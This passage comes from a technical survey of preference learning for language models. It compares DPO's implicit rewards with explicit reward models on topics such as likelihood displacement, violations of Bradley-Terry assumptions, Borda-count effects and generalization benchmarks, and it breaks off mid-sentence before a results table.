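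An explicit reward model's score for $y_3$ is also only a guess. The KL-penalized step helps because reinforcement learning samples from the policy, so the penalty applies directly to $y_3$ if the policy starts to produce it. Song and colleagues show that when all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy's KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. This limit is loose, since it allows a divergence of 100 when scores lie between −5 and 5 and $\beta = 0.1$. They acknowledge that a finite divergence can still amplify errors exponentially, so they also assume that the reference model covers all policies within that limit reasonably well.

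Their method, HyPO, adds this protection to DPO with a KL penalty on unlabelled samples from the policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Its win rate was still below those reported for reinforcement learning with a reward model. Song and colleagues suggest that the reward model may generalize better, which coverage alone does not explain.

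### Labels that always favour one response

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when every label favours $y$ over $y'$, the fitted reward gap grows without limit and the policy's probability of $y'$ goes to zero, whatever the value of beta. The loss for a gap of $g$ is $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, which keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at 10, but never reaches zero.

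This can happen even when true preferences aren't unanimous. If 80% of judges prefer $y$, the true gap is 1.39, but three judges will all agree 52% of the time, and a single judge always gives a one-sided label. Similar pairs with conflicting labels can keep the gap finite if the network has to give them similar gaps. But a network large enough to distinguish every training pair can fit each label separately and push all the gaps towards infinity.

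A scalar reward head trained on the same labels has no finite best fit either, and *Iterative Data Smoothing* reports overfitting in explicit reward models. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is still safer in practice because developers regularize reward models and stop training them early, which keeps reward gaps moderate. The KL-penalized step then changes the log-odds between two responses by the reward gap divided by beta. This doesn't correct a gap that is too large, but developers can raise beta to limit its effect. In DPO, raising beta doesn't change the policy's limit, because the policy can keep moving to widen the implicit reward gap. Developers can also stop DPO early, but this has to limit the reward and the policy at once.

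*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that, for a single preference pair, DPO has no finite optimum, but training the policy to match an explicit reward model does. Adding a KL term also gives a finite optimum. In IPO, a method from Azar and colleagues, the ideal implicit reward is instead a response's win rate against other responses from the data, plus a constant, so the implicit rewards of two responses can never differ by more than 1.

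That makes IPO's scores poor Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose the data contain two responses equally often and 80% of judges prefer the better one. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, the better response has a win rate of 65% and the other 35%. The logistic function turns this gap of 0.3 into a preference of 57.4% instead of 80%, though the order is still right.

The choice of response pairs also matters. Sun and colleagues' error bound for explicit reward models contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is a preference probability. This factor is 4 when judges split evenly and about 101 when 99% of them agree. They conclude that judges should compare responses whose rewards are fairly close.

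### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO's loss can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and of the rejected one by 20. With beta at 0.1, their implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2, a gap of 1.5. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls such a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement".

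Sometimes the chosen response should lose probability. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy lowers the probability of the middle response from 0.300 to 0.292 because the best response gains probability. If judges compared only the two worse responses, DPO would still have to lower the probability of the chosen one to reach the right policy.

Song and colleagues reproduced this with 100 responses that shared 16 numerical features. The preference pairs covered only 50 of the responses and did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised the probability of the best response. When the responses had no features in common, DPO moved probability to unseen responses regardless of their rewards.

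Razin and colleagues explain how the probability can go to the wrong place. A network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, by multiplying its internal summary of the text by a vector for that token. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the summary along the difference between their two vectors. In an invented example, the first entry of each vector stands for agreement and the second for plainness:

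| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (−1, 1) | (−1.2, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Change in logit per step | 1.8 | −2.24 | 2.2 |
| Probability before training | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability after ten steps | 0.24 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.76 |
| Implicit reward ($\beta = 0.1$) | −0.13 | −4.17 | 0.27 |

"No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so most of the effect of disagreement cancels in the difference, and training mainly makes plain answers more likely. "Yes" is also plain, and it gains the most. The implicit reward correctly predicts a 98% probability that judges will prefer "No" to "Never". It also ranks "Yes" above "No", although nobody compared those two.

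Real models behave similarly. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average over ten runs, while "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". These similar drops have very different consequences for a grader.

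The problem also affects safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to teach it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

To find the pairs responsible, they add up the network's internal summaries over all the tokens of each response. With $S^+$ for the chosen response and $S^-$ for the rejected one, their similarity score is

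$$S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2.$$

On subsets of UltraFeedback, higher scores consistently went with larger falls in the probability of chosen responses, while the number of edits separating the two texts predicted almost nothing. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' advice to compare responses with similar rewards, because two responses can be about equally good and still have very different internal summaries.

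*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a related explanation. One training step on a preference pair also raised the probability of paraphrases of the chosen response. If the rejected response is nearly a paraphrase of the chosen one, lowering its probability can lower the chosen response's probability too.

A scalar head's scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so lowering two of them does not force a third to rise. The head can still give "Yes" the wrong score if the model's internal summary of "Yes" resembles that of "No", which is the coverage problem again. The later reinforcement learning may also make chosen responses less likely, as it did in the experiment with 100 responses. But once the policy starts to produce "Yes", the reward model scores it, and a low score pushes its probability back down. Ordinary DPO has no such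 check on responses outside its pairs.

Displacement remains unsolved. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for methods like DPO, and argues that very similar pairs contain useful information even when they are unsuitable for DPO's loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the KL divergence that would stop the probabilities of both responses from falling to zero. Changing the divergence also changes the equation that links the policy to the reward, so beta times the log-ratio would no longer be the right score for such a policy.

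## Whether real preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model

Training can fail to recover the true reward even when judges choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes. If they choose differently, a true reward may not exist. Switching between a scalar head and an implicit reward doesn't help, because both give each response a single number and developers fit both with the same loss. Votes comparing chatbots depart from the model measurably but slightly. There is much less evidence about individual responses, which are what reward models score.

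### What a single score requires

The function that turns a reward gap into a probability is called the link. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function and Thurstone's model a Gaussian one, but any increasing function could serve. People's choices can therefore break the Bradley-Terry model in two ways. Either no scores fit them under any link, or scores do fit, but only with a link that isn't logistic. Four sets of preferences among three responses show the possibilities:

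| A over B | B over C | A over C | Scores fit with the logistic link | Scores fit with some increasing link | Scores can match every majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 73.1% | 88.1% | yes | yes | yes |
| 72.6% | 72.6% | 95.3% | no | yes | yes |
| 73.1% | 73.1% | 60.0% | no | no | yes |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | no | no | no |

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses the term linear stochastic transitivity for preferences that fit a model in which each item has a score and the probability that one item beats another is some increasing function, or link, of the gap between their scores. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two, so A must beat C by at least the larger of the two margins, which is easy to check. The preferences with 60% violate this condition, so no increasing link can fit them.

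The weakest requirement is that, in every pair, most raters prefer the response with the higher score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The last row of the table shows a cycle, which can arise even when every rater is rational. This happens if a third of the raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B.

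### Pooling raters who disagree

Suppose half the raters score A, B and C at 3, 0 and 0, while the other half score them at 3, 3 and 0. Each half obeys the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the pool does not:

| | First half | Second half | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 95.3% | 50.0% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| B over C | 50.0% | 95.3% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| A over C | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 3.00 |

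The first two log-odds add up to 1.95, well short of 3. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best Bradley-Terry fit spaces the scores 1.18 apart and predicts 76.5%, 76.5% and 91.4%. The fitted gap of 1.18 between A and B matches no rater, since half the raters see a gap of 3 and the other half see none.

A different link could fit these three percentages, but not if we add a response D that everyone scores 1.5. The two halves of the pool disagree about which of B and D is better, and overall the pool splits evenly between them. Any strictly increasing link must therefore give B and D the same score. But A beats D 81.8% of the time and B only 72.6% of the time, so no single set of scores fits all four responses.

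Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove what the fitted scores represent in such cases. They assume unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for each response. The Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The reason is that maximum likelihood adjusts each score until the predicted wins equal the actual ones:

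$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(\hat r_a - \hat r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

A response that wins more often needs a higher score to satisfy this equation. In the three-response example, A wins 83.9% of its comparisons on average, B 50% and C 16.1%, so ranking them A, B, C looks sensible.

It can also go wrong. In an example from Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but raters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. At one strength of the effect, the numbers are:

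| | Raters' choices | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A over C | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 75.2% |

Every majority is correct, and A beats both of the others. But B's average win rate is 64.1% to A's 59.9%, so the fit ranks B first, with a score of 1.11 to A's 0.98 and C at zero. B leads only because it beats C so heavily, and without C in the data, the fit would rank A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

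DPO fits the same gaps to the same labels, so it makes the same mistake. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probabilities and beta is 0.1, the fitted policy produces B about 77% of the time and A about 23%. Training a scalar head and then optimizing against it leads to the same policy.

Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of customers and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, but 80% of the labels go against it, and the fitted Bradley-Terry model scores it 1.39 below the alternative. The Borda ranking does agree with average utility when raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution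 for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

They also measured the effect of mixed criteria in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on all the pairs doesn't know which criterion applied. The researchers tested ordinary reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer, and counted how often the harmful answer got the higher score. They also trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each response, to estimate how much of the variation in scores the text accounts for:

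| Training pairs | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness | Variation the text accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The drop to 0.53 shows that the conflict between criteria can be detected without knowing which criterion each rater used, so a wide distribution can serve as a warning. When a version of the model that predicts a full distribution scored each response by the first percentile of that distribution, the harmful answer won only 13.4% of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

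However, pairwise labels are not enough to identify the types of rater who produced them. The pooled percentages of 72.6%, 72.6% and 95.3% could equally come from identical raters with an unusual link function. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Qin and colleagues showed that identifying the types requires rankings of at least three responses.

### Evidence from human votes

The Bradley-Terry model predicts frequent disagreement when scores are close, so disagreement alone is not evidence against it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement of 81% for purely human annotation on objective judgements and 76% on subjective ones. To test the model, researchers need many votes on each pair and pairs that form closed loops. Chatbot Arena provides both, but for pairs of chatbots rather than pairs of individual responses.

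Xing took 57,477 Arena votes, dropped ties, and kept pairs of chatbots with at least 100 votes, which left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then split the log-odds into a part that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder that they cannot. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total variation. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The votes are therefore unlikely to have come from any set of Bradley-Terry scores, but the misfit is only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that is noise. No individual loop of three chatbots stood out. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to borderline significance.

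A larger study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), found that the stronger of two related chatbots wins more often than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. It analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots and allowed the log-odds between related chatbots to be a multiple of their score gap, where Bradley-Terry assumes a multiple of 1. The multiple was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same opponents imply 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multiples of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, in the same order.

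A likely explanation is that near-copies share most of the features that divide people's tastes. The derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula from annotators' biases assumes that the difference between an annotator's two biases has the same spread for every pair. But if two responses are nearly alike, the biases mostly cancel, and the better response wins more consistently. Xing's account of limited attention would suggest the opposite, since near-copies should be hard to tell apart and votes between them closer to even. Related chatbots tied more often, but when voters chose a winner, the votes were more lopsided.

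The error hardly matters for ranking chatbots, since correcting it left the leaderboard almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.9999). In *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), the fitted Bradley-Terry ranking kept the order in only 77% of Arena triples where one chatbot beat a second and the second beat a third. That figure may overstate the problem, because it relies on raw majorities, and a majority based on a few votes can easily favor the wrong chatbot.

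Reward models may be more affected, because their training pairs often consist of two responses from the same policy, which are near-copies in this sense. Bakshi and colleagues point out that a single beta in DPO would then misstate the reward gaps. In a dataset of human choices between summaries, they found a multiple of 1.17 for pairs from the same policy. The effect was not clear in the training portion alone, so they leave the question open.

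There is even less evidence on cycles among single responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human choices between long answers, but it examines transitivity in language-model judges, which do produce cycles. Detecting cycles in human preferences would take many votes per pair. In the example with two kinds of rater, the log-odds depart from additivity by 1.05, but with 100 votes on each of the three pairs the standard error of that figure is 0.57, so even 300 votes would barely reveal a violation this large.

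A theorem by Liu and colleagues gives good reason to distrust the majority preferences of small panels, but no reason to think that the underlying preferences lack a score. They prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, and conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. But in their model, each labeller ranks responses by drawing them one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. The chance that a random labeller ranks one response above another is then the first response's share of the two responses' combined weight, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Scores therefore describe the population's preferences exactly, and the cycles appear because a limited panel is a noisy sample and a long list of responses contains many near-ties.

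### A policy's score under an unknown link

If a single score governs people's choices but the link is unknown, a policy can still express that score. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes that raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $F(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $F$ is an unknown increasing function. The best policy under a limit on the KL divergence has the same form as before, so the reward equals beta times the log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt. Write $h(x,y)$ for the best policy's log-ratio to the reference model. The constant cancels, which leaves

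$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = F\big(\beta\,[h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)]\big) = \Psi\big(h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)\big).$$

The function $\Psi$ combines the unknown link function and $\beta$. The two responses affect the choice only through the difference between their log-ratios, which makes this a single-index model. As in DPO, the policy serves as a reward model, but the link function need not be logistic.

Preference data can determine $h$ only up to a positive factor shared by all prompts and a constant for each prompt. A larger gap between scores gives a larger preference, so the percentages alone give the order of the gaps. The gaps must also add, which fixes their relative sizes. Any curve that converted one set of gaps into another that fits equally well would have to convert the sum of two gaps into the sum of their converted values, and only a straight line through zero does this everywhere. In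 the pooled example, A beats B as often as B beats C, so the scores must be evenly spaced whatever the link. The unknown factor does not matter for training, because the developer sets the scale by choosing how far the policy may move from the reference model.

The result depends on several conditions. The network must be able to express the best policy. If it can't, the index still exists, but the network can only approximate it, and different training methods may produce different approximations. The comparisons must include three or more responses to a prompt, with gaps of many sizes, and must cover what the reference model writes. The most demanding condition is that the same link applies to every pair. Response D in the example with two kinds of rater violates this condition, as do the extra-decisive votes between related chatbots.

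Kallus tested the idea with simulated raters, whose link was the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. With no shift, the link is logistic. With the largest shift, the raters prefer the higher-reward action 56% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 94% of the time when it is 2. In a problem with ten actions and 1,000 preference pairs, all the methods did well without a shift, and DPO got worse as the shift grew. A method that estimates the link by regression while it trains the policy did best at every shift.

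Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B on responses to 5,000 prompts, using another reward model's scores as the true rewards. DPO again did worse as the link moved away from logistic. The most consistent alternative slightly modifies DPO by adding the log-ratio gaps of two preference pairs before applying the logistic loss. Kallus did only four runs and advises reading the results qualitatively. Because Kallus chose the link in both experiments, they show how assuming the wrong link can hurt performance but provide no evidence about which link fits human preferences.

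### When the right order is enough

To pick the best of several drafts, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, so the link between rewards and preference probabilities does not matter. Sun and colleagues therefore replace the logistic link with a weaker assumption, that annotators choose the better response more often as the true gap in quality grows.

When each response has its own free score and pairs are sampled evenly, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, or Borda score. If one underlying score governs choices through any increasing link function, a response with a higher underlying score also has a higher average win rate. The fit therefore gets the order right even when its probabilities are wrong. Training under a KL penalty needs more than the right order, however, and DPO performed worse with the wrong link function in Kallus's experiments.

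Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for models trained only to predict the order, but it requires very clean data. For instance, if a model agrees with 99.75% of the labels, and annotators pick the better response at least 97.3% of the time on nearly every pair, the model is guaranteed to order about 75% of pairs correctly. Human annotators who agree with each other about 80% of the time are far from this standard, so the evidence for order-based training has to come from experiments.

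Their alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier that sees one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted probability is the response's average win rate against the opponents in the data, so with evenly sampled pairs the classifier also ranks by Borda count. In Xing's example it would rank B above A, just as the Bradley-Terry fit does. Dropping the logistic link does not help when no single score fits the preferences.

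### Preference models without a single score

The more radical option is to predict the outcome of each pair directly. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, a network takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Training then becomes a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. Liu and colleagues write the objective, without its KL penalties, as

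$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. In the cycle where each response beats the next with probability 2/3, that policy produces each response with probability 1/3. A policy that favoured A would lose to one that favoured C. In Xing's example, the solution always produces A, which beats both alternatives, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit favours B.

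Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution mixes several responses exactly when no response beats all the others. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the protection is limited. In one of their examples, a response beats the other three with only 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, and the solution produces it every time. The KL penalties used in practice would make this outcome less extreme.

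The price is that a response no longer has a grade of its own. As with a judge that compares responses two at a time, ranking takes many more steps and can end in a cycle, and a program that wants to know how good one response is must first choose an opponent. General preference models reduce the cost by giving each response a vector instead of a number. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes how such a model combines two vectors into a score that changes sign when the responses swap places. With two entries per vector, the simplest version is

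$$s(y, y') = v_1 v_2' - v_2 v_1',$$

and the logistic function turns $s$ into a probability. If every vector has the form $(r, 1)$, the score is $r - r'$, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If three vectors of length 1 point in directions 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next 70.4% of the time, in a cycle.

This flexibility has so far helped very little in predicting human votes. Bakshi and colleagues compared a general preference model and two other flexible models with plain Bradley-Terry scores on held-out Arena votes. The flexible models reduced the average loss by at most 0.02% and did worse than Bradley-Terry on chatbot pairs missing from the training data. A six-parameter correction based on which chatbots were related did better than all of these models, although most of its gain came from predicting ties.

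## How accurately each kind of reward model ranks unseen responses

A scalar head and an implicit reward both depend on the single-score assumption, but they can rank new responses very differently, even when they start from the same network and fit the same training pairs equally well. The scalar head is more accurate in most matched comparisons. Its advantage ranges from zero to more than 40 points depending on the test, though the implicit reward is sometimes more accurate on mathematics and code.

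### Accuracy on new datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B both ways on one of three datasets: votes from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, or UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 picked the better response. They then measured pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the three training sets, the percentages were:

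| Base model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

On the dataset used for training, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of runs. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward loses 3 percentage points of accuracy on shifted data on average, and 7 at most. This loss is larger than it sounds because guessing is already 50% accurate. Across all nine combinations, the implicit reward was 13.5 points more accurate than guessing, and the explicit model was 16.3 points more accurate.

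The other datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also ran two tests with Gemma-2B that changed only one of these at a time. In the first test, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses. In the second, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

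Gemma-2B trained on Arena votes was an exception, ranking pairs from UltraFeedback and Nectar, another chat dataset, about 1 point better with the implicit reward. But when Gemma-2B was trained on HH-RLHF, its implicit reward was 5 points worse on Nectar.

### What the benchmarks found

Benchmarks test public models without retraining them, so they cover more models but control for fewer differences between them. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) evaluated more than 80 models on pairs in which one response was verifiably better, and also on older test sets of human preferences. Chat models trained with DPO did well on many of the new pairs but badly on the older sets. Tulu-2-DPO-70B scored 97.5% on ordinary chat but 52.8% on the older sets, barely better than guessing. RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model a tenth of its size, scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 75.3%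 on the older sets.

Lambert and colleagues also scored ten DPO models without their reference models, and accuracy clearly fell, as the equation for plain log-probability predicts.

*RM-Bench* (2024) found the opposite, with DPO models doing better than models with a scalar head. Its pairs test whether a model can detect subtle errors and ignore style, but style misled even strong reward models. Skywork-Reward, among the best at the time, ranked only 46.6% of pairs correctly when style favored the worse response. Neither benchmark compared models trained on the same data, so they may disagree partly because they included different public models.

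*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses to the same task in different styles, such as terse and formal or long and casual. For each response, they then wrote a prompt that it fits better than the other three do. Every response is right for one prompt and wrong for the others, so a reward model that ignored the prompt and scored only general quality, length or polish would rank exactly 50% of pairs correctly.

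Two of the models Zhou and Li tested, both from the Tulu 3 project, share an 8-billion-parameter base. The model with a scalar head ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO model 55.4%. The scalar-head model picked the best of all four responses 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. The scalar-head model led in all four subject areas, by 5 to 9 points. Zhou and Li did not train either model, so differences in training may contribute to the gap.

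The accuracy of generative reward models depended heavily on the format of their judgments. When Qwen3-235B ranked all four responses at once, it ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, almost the same as the 70.0% for the best scalar head, an 8-billion-parameter model. But it gave the same order for three paraphrases of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the scalar head. Qwen2.5-7B got 66.8% as a verifier but only 43.8% when it graded each response separately. The lower score is below chance, probably because separate grades often tie and the benchmark counts a tie as an error.

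*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. In the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with a scalar head, came first with 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5%. Gemini was better at mathematics (89.8% to 77.6%) but worse at telling on-topic answers from ones that missed the question (80.5% to 98.4%). The Skywork model scored only 66.3% at picking the response that followed a precise instruction, such as answering without the letter u.

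### How one training step changes other scores

The benchmarks don't explain why two ways of reading a score off the same network generalize differently. Razin and colleagues, whose Hamiltonian-cycle experiment showed that a policy can grade answers it cannot write, looked for the cause in the training steps. They asked how training on one pair of responses changes the score of a response outside that pair.

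They first assume that training leaves the network's internal summaries of texts fixed and changes only the last layer. Write $h(x,y)$ for the summary of a prompt and response, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the chosen and rejected responses. One step changes a scalar head's score for another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x, \bar y) \cdot \big(h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-)\big),$$

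where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the current scores give to the wrong outcome. The score rises if the new response's summary is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. The wording matters only through the summaries. Since these largely encode meaning, a response can gain from a training pair with which it shares no words.

For the implicit reward, the last layer contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The change is then a sum over all pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response:

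$$\Delta r \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big(\sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y^+)\, h(\bar x, \bar y_{<k}) \cdot h(x, y^+_{<l}) - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y^-)\, h(\bar x, \bar y_{<k}) \cdot h(x, y^-_{<l})\Big).$$

Here $\bar y_{<k}$ is the part of the response before its $k$-th token. Similar summaries still matter, but each term has a weight $\rho$ that depends on the tokens themselves. Let $a$ be the token in the new response and $b$ the token in the training response, and let $p$ and $q$ be the policy's next-token probabilities at those two positions. Then

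$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\, q(v),$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. The weight is always positive for matching tokens. For different tokens it can be negative, most easily when each would be likely in the other's place. Synonyms are often tokens of this kind, so rewarding one wording can lower the score of another that means the same.

An invented example with one-word answers shows the difference. Judges prefer "Yes" to "No", and nobody has compared "Sure" with "Never". Suppose the first entry of each answer's summary stands for agreement and the second for plainness, so that the summaries are (1, 1) for "Yes", (1, −1) for "Sure", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−1, −1) for "Never". Leaving out the step size and the factor $\beta^2$, and setting the prompt's summary to length 1, one step has these effects:

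| | Yes | Sure | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change in the scalar head's score | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Change in the implicit reward | +0.6 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The scalar head has learned to score agreement higher, so it now ranks "Sure" above "Never". The implicit reward has learned only about "Yes" and "No". Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of "Yes" lowers those of "Sure" and "Never" by the same amount, so their order is still undecided.

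### Unseen words in theory

Theorem 2 in Razin and colleagues extends this example to a whole training run. It assumes that the summaries stay fixed, every response is a single token, both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small. The test pairs consist of tokens that appear in no training response. Both reward models then reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training, counting ties as half right.

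If a token never occurs in a training response, the gradient on its vector is zero, so the vector never changes. The gap between the implicit rewards of two such tokens depends only on how much their vectors have changed, so it stays at zero.

The scalar head ranks unseen responses better because it uses the network's representation of the whole answer. Training turns the head's weights towards the direction that separates chosen from rejected answers by the widest margin. After enough steps, the head correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that there will be many such pairs, because their number depends on how well the original network represents the answers.

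The restriction to unseen responses is essential. According to Razin and colleagues, Im and Li proved under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

The theorem depends just as much on holding the summaries fixed. In the earlier experiment where OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" became more likely although it was in no training pair. Training the whole model can therefore change the relative scores of unseen tokens, for better or worse. The theorem rules out one way an implicit reward could generalize, but it doesn't imply that real ones will rank unseen responses with only 50% accuracy.

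### Reworded answers

In the first experiment, Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters of four small models, with three runs each. They used prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing answers by hand. The agreeing answers were always the chosen ones. They trained the models on 80 prompts and tested them on 40 others, with both the original answers and reworded ones.

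With the original answers, both kinds of reward model were always right, on both old and new prompts. With reworded answers, the explicit reward models were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. Generative reward models based on the probability of "Yes" were also always right. Other learning rates and values of beta gave similar results.

An accuracy of 2% is far below the 50% expected from chance, so the implicit reward must have learned something that reliably ranks the answers the wrong way round. The wording suggests that the model learned to make "My" less likely as a first word. In training, two of the four disagreeing answers began "My judgement:" and no agreeing answer began with "My". Both of the reworded agreeing answers began "My response would be", so such a model would give them a lower reward. This fits the theory that implicit rewards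 rely on tokens, but it also means that the 2% depends heavily on a few phrases, and other rewordings might have given a much higher figure.

### Chat, mathematics and code

The larger experiment used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained each on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, again with three runs each. They tested on 200 held-out pairs, and on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. These are token-level shifts, since the meaning stays about the same. For a change of subject they used mathematics and code from RewardBench and problems from RewardMATH, another mathematics benchmark. They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

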